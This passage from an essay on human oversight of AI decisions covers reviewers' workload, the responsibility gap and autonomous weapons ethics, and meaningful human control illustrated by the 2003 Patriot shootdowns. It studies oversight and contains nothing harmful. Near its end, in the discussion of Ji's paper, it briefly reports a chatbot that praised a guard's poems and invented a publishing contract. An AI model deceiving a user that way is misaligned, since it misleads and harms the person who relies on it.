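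Planted cases may improve attention as well as measure it. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers searching for rare targets missed fewer of them if they had short spells of practice with many targets and immediate feedback. But rarity had mainly made the volunteers less willing to report a target, rather than less able to tell targets from other items, and the practice restored their willingness. If reviewers of AI advice respond in the same way, planted errors will make them readier to override the AI, including when it is right, so the method is worth using only if reviewers have become too passive.

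### The job around the screen

A better interface won't help a reviewer who lacks the time to use it or the authority to act on what it shows. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) provide a framework for checking such conditions. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people, and they judge it by whether it reduces harm.

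The framework separates the work itself from three levels of oversight. At a hospital, a radiologist might correct one report, a developer might notice the software's accuracy drifting and retrain it, and a compliance officer might enforce the rules on its use. At each level, people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. To monitor well, they must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the skill and authority to act, and there must still be something they can do.

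Gaube and colleagues turned this into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people were officially responsible for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. The template can therefore expose gaps in a plan, but these examples don't show whether organisations that fill it in prevent more harm.

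Oversight can also fail because the job is dull. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. One said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

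For the last few weeks of the study, the researchers added six features. Tutors could filter the conversations, save some for later, share them with each other, message students and receive feedback on their comments. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once to reflect the tutors' comments. Tutors valued filtering and sharing most. But reviewers who filter for interesting conversations may miss errors in the dull ones, and the study measured the quality of the work, not how many errors the tutors caught.

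The tutors still doubted that their comments mattered, since the assistant had changed only once. They also contradicted each other about how it should behave, because nobody had decided, for instance, whether it should give students more hints or fewer. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can show reviewers where they disagree, but that somebody responsible for the system has to choose the standard.

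### When the extra time is worth it

Designs that make people think usually use up some of the time that the machine saved. If software cuts a task from 60 seconds to 30 and the design adds 20, two-thirds of the saving is gone. Over 1,000 decisions, the extra 20 seconds each add up to about five and a half hours. If five more decisions are right as a result, each improvement takes about 67 minutes of work, which is a reasonable amount of time to prevent a missed cancer but too much to prevent a misfiled invoice.

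Correcting each additional error takes more time as the machine becomes more accurate. A 99% accurate machine makes ten errors in 1,000 decisions, so a design that raises the correction rate by 20 percentage points fixes two more of them. That works out to nearly three hours per additional correction, even if the design never leads anyone to reject a right answer. Miller accepts that recommendations may be the better choice for decisions made at scale.

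Urgent decisions also leave little time for forcing people to think before they see the AI's advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* cites an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the advice before deciding rather than after. Explanations that make advice quick to check can still save time and help people catch errors, but they are possible only where an answer is easier to check than to find.

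Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. A hospital could have a radiologist record her own reading first when the software's confidence is low, and show her its answer immediately in all other cases. This would avoid most of the delay but miss the software's high-confidence errors, so she should also record her own reading first for a small random sample of the other scans.

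## Ethical arguments for and against a human decision-maker

Helping a radiologist judge the software's advice makes sense only if she should be the one to judge it, and there may be moral reasons to keep her in that role even when the software does better alone. Philosophers have developed most of these arguments for a much harsher case, autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval.

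Some arguments about machine decision-makers concern results, and others concern who decides. An argument against the machine is about who decides if it would still count even if the machine never erred more than a person. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins use a similar test in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They set aside worries about poor target recognition, which better engineering might remove, and keep only the objections that would hold even if the weapons achieved a just aim with the fewest possible casualties. An argument for the machine is about who decides if it would still count even if the machine never erred less than a person.

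### Harming fewer people

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known moral case for robots in war. In outline, it runs:

1. An army ought to fight in whatever way wrongly harms the fewest people.
2. Robots could come to obey the laws of war more reliably than human soldiers do.
3. An army that had such robots ought therefore to use them.

*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* explains that Arkin asks only that a robot do better than the average soldier, a standard that may be quite low. In a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the army's Surgeon General, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About 10% reported mistreating them. A robot has no desire for revenge, and since it has no life to protect, it can hold its fire until its target is confirmed. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous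 Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that there are strong moral reasons to develop such weapons, even ignoring cost and military advantage, and that any case for a ban must outweigh those reasons.

Arkin's argument depends entirely on results. If robots wrongly killed as many people as soldiers do, it would give an army no reason to prefer them. Although the survey shows how badly people can behave, it isn't evidence that a robot can recognise a man trying to surrender.

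Counting errors per attack can also mislead. If robots halved the wrongful deaths in each attack, but political leaders then ordered three times as many attacks because fewer of their own soldiers were at risk, total wrongful deaths would rise by half. The first premise supports the least harmful arrangement available, which might be a soldier with a weapon designed not to fire at protected targets.

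### Treating like cases alike

Human judges can treat similar people very differently. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum decisions, found that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. If courts should treat similar cases alike, and software gives the same answer whenever the facts in the file are the same, courts have a reason to let software decide.

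MacIntosh (2017) favours automating the administration and enforcement of law as much as possible. He thinks giving this work to a robot is little different in principle from giving it to soldiers, police officers and lawyers, as societies already do, because nobody directly controls them either.

Unlike Arkin's argument, this one partly passes the reverse test. Suppose the judges and the software both got 20% of cases wrong. An applicant who lost because she was assigned the strict judge would have a complaint that nobody could make about the software. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky adds that automation could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher takes this seriously but warns that designers can build their own biases into the software.

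The best reply to the consistency argument is that software is consistent in its mistakes too. If three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated, only about one good applicant in 1,000 will be rejected by all three. If they all use the same software, they will reject the same 10%, so one in ten will be rejected by all three. Software also treats cases as alike when their files match, even if the people differ in a way that only came up at a hearing.

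Courts could get much of the consistency of automated decisions without giving up human judges. Software could alert a judge when she is about to depart from her colleagues' decisions in similar cases, and she would then decide whether this case is different.

### The responsibility gap

It is fair to hold someone responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over it, which means she knew the relevant facts and could have acted otherwise. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), describes how people usually apply this rule to machines. The manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and anyone who uses it as specified takes responsibility for the consequences. Someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

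Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping, then runs into a child. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on. A *responsibility gap* is a harm like this, caused by an automated system, for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible.

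Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument is roughly this:

1. Waging war is permissible only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers and the commander cannot justly bear it, because the weapon made a choice that they could neither predict nor control.
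3. The weapon cannot bear it either, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
4. Waging war with such weapons is therefore impermissible.

The argument about responsibility holds even if a weapon errs only as often as a person, because there would still be some deaths that nobody answered for. Skerker and colleagues observe that the argument would lose its force if the weapon never erred, because there would be no mistakes to blame anyone for. Sparrow would disagree, because he thinks someone must take responsibility even for lawful killings. He argues that an army that does not ensure this treats its enemies "like vermin".

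Most critics attack the second premise. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that a commander can have enough control without controlling each shot. If she knows that sending the weapon to a village may kill people who would otherwise live, their deaths depend on her order. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the whole argument as incoherent. Either the weapon makes genuine decisions and is responsible for them, or the decisions belong to the people behind it.

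Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who makes choices his commander doesn't control but is too young to take the blame. The comparison may help his critics more than him, because courts do punish adults who send children to fight. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting and using child soldiers, though not of everything they did. A court could likewise punish a commander for using a weapon she had no good reason to trust.

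Other critics doubt that the gap exists or that it matters. Daniel Tigard (2021) argued that responsibility covers several practices, including asking for explanations and correcting bad behaviour, and that people can adapt some of them even to machines. Peter Königs (2022) asked why a gap, if there was one, would be a serious moral problem. Matthias himself says that society uses taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, such as an operator losing a remote-controlled Mars rover in a sandstorm. A state could compensate the injured child in the same way.

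Using AI to compensate for human limits would not satisfy a family that wanted someone to answer for a death. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever military robots do. That might make a general more careful about using them. But if she could not have foreseen or prevented a bombing by the robots, punishing her for it would still be a strange kind of justice, even with her consent.

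Himmelreich's reply works well for harms that a commander could foresee, but much less well for unforeseeable ones like the galloping dog. However, ordinary machines also have unforeseeable accidents, and nobody concludes that a person must approve everything those machines do. The argument is therefore a good reason to make someone answer for the decision to use a system and for the limits placed on it, but a weaker reason to have a person approve each decision. Matthias and Sparrow both doubt that such approval would work.

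Matthias discusses software used to look for lung cancer where there is no experienced pathologist. He points out that nobody would need the software if every clinic had an expert to check it. Sparrow expects battles to become too fast for human approval. He also asks whether a fighter pilot is responsible for destroying an aircraft that an AI wrongly labelled as hostile. The pilot makes the final decision, but has no time to check the label.

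### Moral crumple zones

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for the nearest human operator, who takes the blame when an automated system fails despite having had little control. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open, and the operators misjudged the state of the reactor. Many accounts emphasised the operators' errors over the design that had misled them. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the woman in the driver's seat and found no basis for charging Uber.

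Suppose a welfare office uses software that recommends stopping 150 people's benefits each day, and an official has to approve every recommendation. She has about three minutes for each and can't see how the software reached its answer. Her manager asks for a written reason only when she disagrees. If a family wrongly loses its income, the file will show that she approved it. The company that sold the software and the manager who set the pace can both truthfully say that a person made the decision.

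Oversight like this hides a responsibility gap without closing it, because it is still unfair to hold the official responsible for an error she had no real chance of catching. The family may be worse off than if the software had decided alone, since it would then be obvious that the office had to answer for the software. The office also has less reason to fix the software if it can discipline the official instead.

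An operator can still deserve part of the blame. The operator in Tempe was streaming a video when she should have been watching the road. Elish objects to blame that is out of proportion to control, and an employer can correct the imbalance by giving the reviewer more time and authority or by taking the blame itself. It is harder to say how much control would make the blame fair. Theories of meaningful human control propose criteria for this, such as whether the system's actions can be traced to a person who understands it.

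### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, thought that autonomous weapons might be wrong even if they hit only lawful targets. His argument from dignity can be put like this:

1. Killing a person respects her dignity only if someone has considered her as a human being and judged her death necessary.
2. A machine processes her as data and cannot understand what a life is worth.
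3. Letting a machine decide to kill her therefore violates her dignity, even if a person would have made the same decision.

In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel in arguing that a soldier must have some relationship to the person he attacks and acknowledge what makes that person a legitimate target. If a robot chooses the target, in an important sense nobody decides whether that person should live.

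The usual reply is that accepted weapons don't meet this standard either. An artillery crew firing at a position several miles away doesn't consider each soldier in it. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) argues for this reason that the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons is an illusion. Skerker and colleagues add that poison gas and napalm are disrespectful because they cause needless suffering, which autonomous weapons need not do. Using an autonomous weapon that spared every civilian might even show more respect for human life than having a thoughtful pilot drop a bomb.

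They still think Heyns and Sparrow are partly right, because of an implicit contract between soldiers. Each soldier gives up the right not to be attacked, but only if the attacker can understand the value of the life they are taking. A robot can't understand that value because it has no life of its own to lose and no projects that death would cut short, so a commander who sends one breaks the contract.

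This explains why a robot might differ from a long-range gun, which a person aims. But it rests on a disputed theory of war, and Skerker and colleagues offer it mainly to explain why people find killing by robots repugnant. It is also unclear why soldiers would insist on such terms. A soldier who knew that robots were much better at recognising surrender might prefer a contract that let the enemy use them.

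Outside war, the dignity argument is strongest where people already expect individual attention. A defendant at a sentencing hearing can speak to the judge and try to change her mind, and he would lose that chance if software set the sentence. The family in the welfare example would lose much less, because the official spent three minutes on their case and never met them. Dignity is therefore a reason to keep a human decision-maker only if that human considers the person.

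### Acting for moral reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for objections to autonomous weapons that no technical advance could remove, and published two in 2015. Danaher sets out one of them on his blog, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015):

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement can be reduced to a complete set of rules.
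2. It cannot, because any such set would sometimes give answers that strike us as wrong.
3. Machines therefore cannot exercise moral judgement.

Danaher doubts the first premise because a machine can learn from examples without anyone writing down the rules. Language models have since made that objection much stronger, because they learn how people reason about right and wrong from vast amounts of text and can discuss exceptions that no programmer thought of. Engineers therefore don't need a complete set of moral rules to build a machine that responds to moral considerations, though this does not prove that language models exercise moral judgement.

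The other objection is about motives. Most people would object to sending a soldier who joined the army because he hates the enemy's race, even if he attacked only lawful targets and killed the same people a decent soldier would. This suggests that soldiers ought to kill for the right reasons. Purves and his colleagues argue that a machine has no beliefs or desires, so it can't act for any reason, and an army ought not to send it.

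Skerker and colleagues accept that a machine that can't act for the right reasons also can't act for the wrong ones, which counts in its favour. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill* (2022) concludes that such a machine is morally preferable to real soldiers, who will probably act for the right reasons but may not. Only an ideal army, whose soldiers always acted for the right reasons, would have the advantage that the objection assumes.

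Even if motives matter, someone has to decide how much they matter compared with mistakes. Danaher compares a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time to a machine that does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, choosing the soldier would mean 150 more attacks on the wrong target, and his good intentions would do nothing for the victims. Purves and his colleagues concede that a large enough difference in mistakes could outweigh their objection, and the same is true of any other argument that passes the test.

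In most civilian work, motives matter even less. A woman waiting for her mammogram result wants a correct reading and is unlikely to mind whether the reader cared about her. But she might mind very much if a machine decided whether to forgive or condemn her, because a sincere attitude is part of forgiveness and condemnation.

### Legitimacy and the right to a human decision

Governments can fine people, jail them and take away their benefits, so their decisions need to be legitimate as well as accurate. Danaher uses the word *algocracy* for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. His objection to it has two premises:

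1. Legitimate public decision procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

He illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is free shelf space, which saves space and time, but no worker can find anything without the software. Danaher fears that, as agencies add one useful system after another, public administration could become similarly hard to follow without software. If an algorithm picks likely tax evaders for audit, he thinks citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, not just be told that it is used.

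Having an official review the algorithm doesn't reassure him. If nobody can interpret the algorithm, the official can't second-guess it, and if only specialists can interpret it, the public has to trust the specialists. But he doesn't think governments should simply reject algorithms. He holds that legitimacy depends on results as well as procedure, and that a tax agency that catches more evaders can pay for better public services.

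Volkov (2025) replies in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity makes a decision illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. An official who hides her reasons may wrong a citizen because she owed him an explanation, whereas algorithms don't seem to have such obligations. Volkov is right about the algorithm, but the government that uses it still owes the citizen an explanation.

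The legal scholar Aziz Huq made the broadest attack on these arguments in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He examined four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the state's duty to give each case reasoned attention, and harmful side effects on others. He found that none of them justified a general right. Human decisions often have the same failings as machine ones, since officials can be biased, hurried and unable to explain their own choices accurately. Huq usually prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court if the machine was discriminatory or unfair.

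This is a strong reply to anyone who compares real software with an ideal official, but it leaves room for narrower rights to a human decision. A defendant who may go to prison has far more reason to want a human hearing than someone appealing a parking fine, even if no single principle covers both. Huq's alternative would also revive Danaher's worry about depending on specialists, because judges and lawyers would have to decide whether a machine was well calibrated.

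The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) defends human officials on the grounds that a liberal state needs people inside it who disagree and can resist, which protects citizens from tyranny. A government that wants to round up its opponents needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some may refuse, delay or warn the victims, whereas software would carry out the order without objecting.

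It is hard to say whether this argument passes the test, because that depends on what counts as an error. If an error means a failure to carry out the government's policy, the software makes none and the argument still counts. But the software makes a great many errors if an error means an unjust arrest, and the argument is then about results. Either way, accuracy trials can't refute it, because it doesn't depend on the official being better than the machine at ordinary decisions.

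Officials can also resist good laws. Before 1965, county registrars across the American South used their discretion to keep black citizens from voting, and a machine that applied the same rule to everyone would have treated those citizens better. A state could try to get the benefits of both officials and machines by automating routine decisions while requiring human consent for the gravest uses of force, such as mass arrests.

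### The loss of moral skill

Deskilling can also affect people's ability to make moral decisions, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls *moral deskilling*. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, expects it to follow as people delegate decisions to AI, unless they make an effort to prevent it. Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, discusses automated weapons, new media and social robots. Her argument comes to this:

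1. People need moral skills to develop practical wisdom and a good character.
2. They acquire and keep these skills by practising them.
3. Machines that make moral decisions for people take away some of the practice.
4. Such machines therefore put people's wisdom and character at risk.

Part of this concern is about results. A judge who has approved sentences proposed by software for ten years may no longer notice when one is cruel, much as a radiologist may lose the ability to spot what software misses. But Vallor's argument also holds if a machine would decide equally well, because wisdom and good character would still be worth having. Vallor doesn't think the loss of moral skill is inevitable. The same technologies could improve people's moral skills, though she doubts that market and cultural forces are pushing in that direction.

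The most serious difficulty is that if software would sentence defendants more justly than a judge, keeping the judge in charge to preserve her moral skill means that some defendants serve unjust sentences. That seems indefensible when the difference is large. Judges could instead practise on past cases, as radiologists can on old scans. Radiologists can check their readings against biopsy results, but no such result shows whether a past sentence was right. Judges would have to argue about it with colleagues, which may be better practice than deciding alone.

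Even when software makes the decisions, people still have to choose what it should aim for and which mistakes are worse. These choices affect far more people than a judge's sentence in a single case does. But few people would make them, so most judges would lose the opportunity to exercise moral judgement every day, as they do now.

### The person the decision is about

Most of these arguments are about the soldier, judge or official who decides. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on human oversight has the same focus, and examines whether a judge or doctor uses AI well much more than whether the defendant or patient can understand, question and influence what happens to them.

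Ji takes the term *opting* from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for decisions that change a person's life, are hard to reverse and close off other possible lives. A person opts if she recognises such a choice as her own to make. She drifts if she commits herself to a path through small steps without noticing. The *illusion of opting* arises when AI gives people what looks like a meaningful choice while weakening their ability to make one.

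Suppose a school uses software to predict how well each 15-year-old would do in different courses. It ranks vocational training first for one girl, a counsellor checks the ranking and agrees, and the girl accepts. Despite the safeguards of human review and consent, the ranking may have made university look unrealistic before she had thought about whether she wanted to go. Even a perfectly accurate prediction might not show which life she would value, because the life she chose would change what she values.

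Ji proposes three duties for those who build and use such systems. *Existential honesty* means admitting which questions a prediction leaves open and which values it is based on. *Ecological rationality* means fitting advice to people's actual circumstances, since a girl with no other adviser may treat the ranking as final, while one with educated parents treats it as one opinion among several. *Counterfactual reparation* means preserving the options a person didn't take, where possible, and helping them return to those options if the advice turns out badly. The school could keep a record of the software's assumptions and let the girl switch courses a year later.

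Ji's paper is a philosophical argument and does not measure how often AI has this effect. Its most vivid case is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry. A chatbot praised his poems, invented a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to meet an agent who never came. Because the chatbot deceived him, the case is weak evidence about the effects of accurate advice. The illusion is also hard to detect, because the girl might have chosen vocational training anyway. Human advisers have long steered poorer children away from university, so a counsellor might narrow her options just as the software did.

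For that reason, Ji's argument favours giving the person affected some power of her own, such as the right to see the reasons, challenge them and reopen the decision, but it doesn't clearly favour a human decision-maker. A school could grant these rights whether a counsellor or the software made the recommendation, and it could also keep the counsellor and grant none of them.

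## What meaningful human control requires

A welfare official with only three minutes for each case has too little control to deserve blame for a wrong decision. Campaigners, philosophers and diplomats use the term *meaningful human control* for control that keeps people responsible for what a system does, and they have debated how much is enough. They have mostly argued about weapons, but their answers also apply to hospitals, courts and cars.

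### From a slogan to a checklist

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns against the harm weapons cause, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. That promise could mean very little, since someone who launches a weapon and lets it search a whole region for targets for a week still controls it in a sense. Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful human control over each attack.

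*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), by the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, sets out three requirements. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to be sure that the attack is lawful. Engineers must also have tested the weapon, and the army must have trained its operators to control it. A person who automatically presses a button whenever a lamp lights up is in the loop but does not meet this standard. Horowitz and Scharre also warned against a standard so high that it would rule out ordinary weapons such as homing torpedoes, which may find their targets only after a submarine has fired them.

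The checklist doesn't specify when a human has to make the decision. Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro thought that a person must start each attack close to when it takes place. Mark Roorda thought that commanders could keep control by following NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons, even if nobody took part in the attack itself. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that such proposals are hard to assess without a theory of control, and they borrowed one from the philosophy of free will.

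### Guidance control

The theory comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Suppose a learner in a car with two sets of controls turns right. Her instructor would have taken over if she had tried to go left, so the car would have gone right whatever she did. She still guided the car, and she is responsible for the turn in a way that a passenger isn't. Fischer and Ravizza call her control of the car *guidance control*.

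A person has guidance control over an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is her own. The process responds to reasons if she would recognise strong reasons to act differently and, in enough circumstances, act on them. Someone with severe agoraphobia may know that she ought to go outside to help an injured stranger and still be unable to, so she lacks guidance control over staying inside. The process is her own if she sees that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly blame her for them. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. A person who decides by tossing a coin is still responsible for her action, because she knows she is relying on chance.

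Fischer and Ravizza were thinking mainly of what goes on in one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine, its operators and the interface between them as part of the process by which people act. They turn responding to reasons into the *tracking* condition and ownership into the *tracing* condition, and consider both necessary for meaningful human control.

### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The name comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan sees Federer about to win the Wimbledon final, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won. In fact, rain has stopped play and the channel is showing last year's final. Federer wins later that day. The fan's belief is true, but he would have held it even if Federer had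 lost, so he doesn't know it.

A weapon that checks for children near a target has to meet a similar standard:

- if children were there, it would report them
- if no children were there, it would not report them

It must also change what it does when its commander's reasons change, for instance by calling off the attack when she would.

An image classifier that told wolves from huskies shows how a system can fail to meet the condition. It did well on its test pictures, but it was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The F-16's ground-collision system comes much closer to meeting the condition, because it does not intervene while the pilot may have a good reason to fly low, and when it does intervene, it does what she would want.

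Designers can also simplify the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control in a lane that cyclists can't enter.

### Tracing

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects. She must also understand that others may fairly hold her responsible for those effects.

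A person can be responsible for a harm even if she was not in control when it happened. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a collision, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would drive. A pilot who hands over to a collision-avoidance system for a few seconds can likewise be responsible for the outcome, because it was her job to check beforehand that the system would let her do what she ought to do. If the manufacturer made that check impossible, the manufacturer is responsible instead.

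Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose a weapon's programmers know that it confuses ambulances with army trucks, but assume that commanders will take this into account. The commanders accept responsibility for the weapon, but they were poorly trained and overestimate its reliability. Nobody both understands the weapon's flaw and accepts responsibility for its use, so if it destroys an ambulance, there is a responsibility gap.

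### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar and software find and classify aircraft and missiles, and its interceptors destroy them. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

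According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was probably not working. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice at recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

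On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, and the system, which was in automatic mode, then fired by itself.

The tracking condition failed in both cases. Commanders wanted to destroy Iraqi missiles and spare allied aircraft, but the software could not reliably tell them apart. In the Tornado's case, the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of just those Iraq might have had, so a friendly aircraft on the wrong flight path could match them. Like the snow behind the wolves, the flight path was only loosely connected with whether the object was an enemy missile.

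Even a very low error rate would have been dangerous. A task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board counted nine engagements with ballistic missiles in 30 days of operations, during which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong.

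Tracing is more debatable. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, found that tests had revealed misclassification before the war, but that neither the software upgrades nor the training had dealt with it properly. The testers knew about the weakness, but the crews had to answer for the firing, much as in the ambulance example. Senior officers could arguably have understood the problem, though, because the army had the test results. On that view, responsibility traces to the people who accepted the software and designed the training, and the crews bear little of it.

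The task force recommended more operator involvement and control. That would help only if operators also got better information and practice at questioning the software. The crew that fired on the Tornado could already have held fire, but they spent the minute they had confirming a label they had no good way to check.

### Control without a decision in the moment

Applying the two conditions to cases from earlier in the debate often leads to a different conclusion than asking whether a person was in the loop.

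| Case | Did a person approve the action? | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 system saves an unconscious pilot | No | Met | Met, if the engineers and the air force understand its limits and answer for them |
| Patriot crew fires at the Tornado | Yes | Not met | Not met by the crew |
| Official approves 150 benefit decisions a day | Yes | Not met if the software ignores facts that should stop a cut | Not met by the official |
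| Hospital's software sends all-clear letters | No | Met if it reliably responds to signs of cancer | Met if someone who knows how many cancers it misses answers for using it |

A system that compensates for human limits can therefore preserve meaningful human control, while one designed to support human judgement can fail to do so. This weakens the argument that a person must make each decision so that someone is responsible for it. But it does not excuse a hospital that buys the software, leaves the risk threshold at the factory setting and never finds out how many cancers the software misses.

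Deciding in advance also has limits. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to destroy tanks in a valley, and it can't recognise a column of refugees. She may be confident that no refugees will enter the valley in the next ten minutes, but not in the next ten hours. The weapon will do what she has reason to want only while her information is still accurate. Unless she can update its orders or recall it, she has to restrict how long it runs and where it goes. These restrictions matter even more when the weapon acts too fast for a human to approve what it does.

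### Which reasons, and whose

Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that "reasons" is ambiguous. A *motivating* reason is what moves someone to act, and a *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. A woman who wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative one. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had ranked a driver's reasons by how close they are to the action, from her intention to steer right to her plan to get home and be rested for work. Veluwenkamp objects that the reasons they ranked are intentions and plans, and that people can be mistaken at every level of the ranking. He argues that a system should track normative reasons, because the theories of responsibility behind the tracking condition concern normative reasons.

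This reading is safer, but it has trouble with a case from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. A commander knows that her weapon can't obey the laws of war and uses it anyway for an unlawful attack. They think she is plainly to blame and has meaningful control, since the weapon does what she wants. But if meaningful control requires the weapon to track normative reasons, she lacks it, because the weapon ignores the facts that count against the attack. A defender of Veluwenkamp could reply that the system includes the commander, who was able to recognise those facts and call off the attack. That seems right, but it makes the weapon's own responsiveness to reasons less important than the theory suggests.

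People's reasons can also conflict. A driver wants to overtake a cyclist, the cyclist wants more room, and the law forbids crossing the solid centre line. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think the car should follow society's traffic rules over the driver's personal interpretation of them, but they accept that people can disagree about whose reasons are relevant. Veluwenkamp raises a deeper problem for using tracking to decide who is responsible. On many versions of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, everybody has the same reasons to bring about the best outcome. A system that tracks the driver's reasons then tracks everyone else's too, so tracking can't identify her as the person responsible.

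Whether a developer's reasons should count became a practical question when Anthropic sought assurances from the Pentagon that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory allows a system to track its designers' reasons, but it does not settle whether a government should let a supplier set the limits.

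### From theory to requirements

Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues made the theory more practical in *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (2022). They propose four properties and discuss how they apply to automated cars and hiring software. The right-hand column applies the properties to a hospital whose software clears low-risk mammograms.

| Property | What the hospital would do |
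|---|---|
| An explicit range of morally significant situations in which the system may operate | List the patients whose scans the software may clear, perhaps excluding women who have had cancer |
| People and AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other | Make sure that staff know what "low risk" means to the software and what it can't see |
| A person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system | Hold the manager who sets the threshold responsible for missed cancers, not a radiologist who never saw the scans |
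| Clear links between the AI's actions and people who know they are responsible | Record which version and threshold produced each letter, and who approved them |

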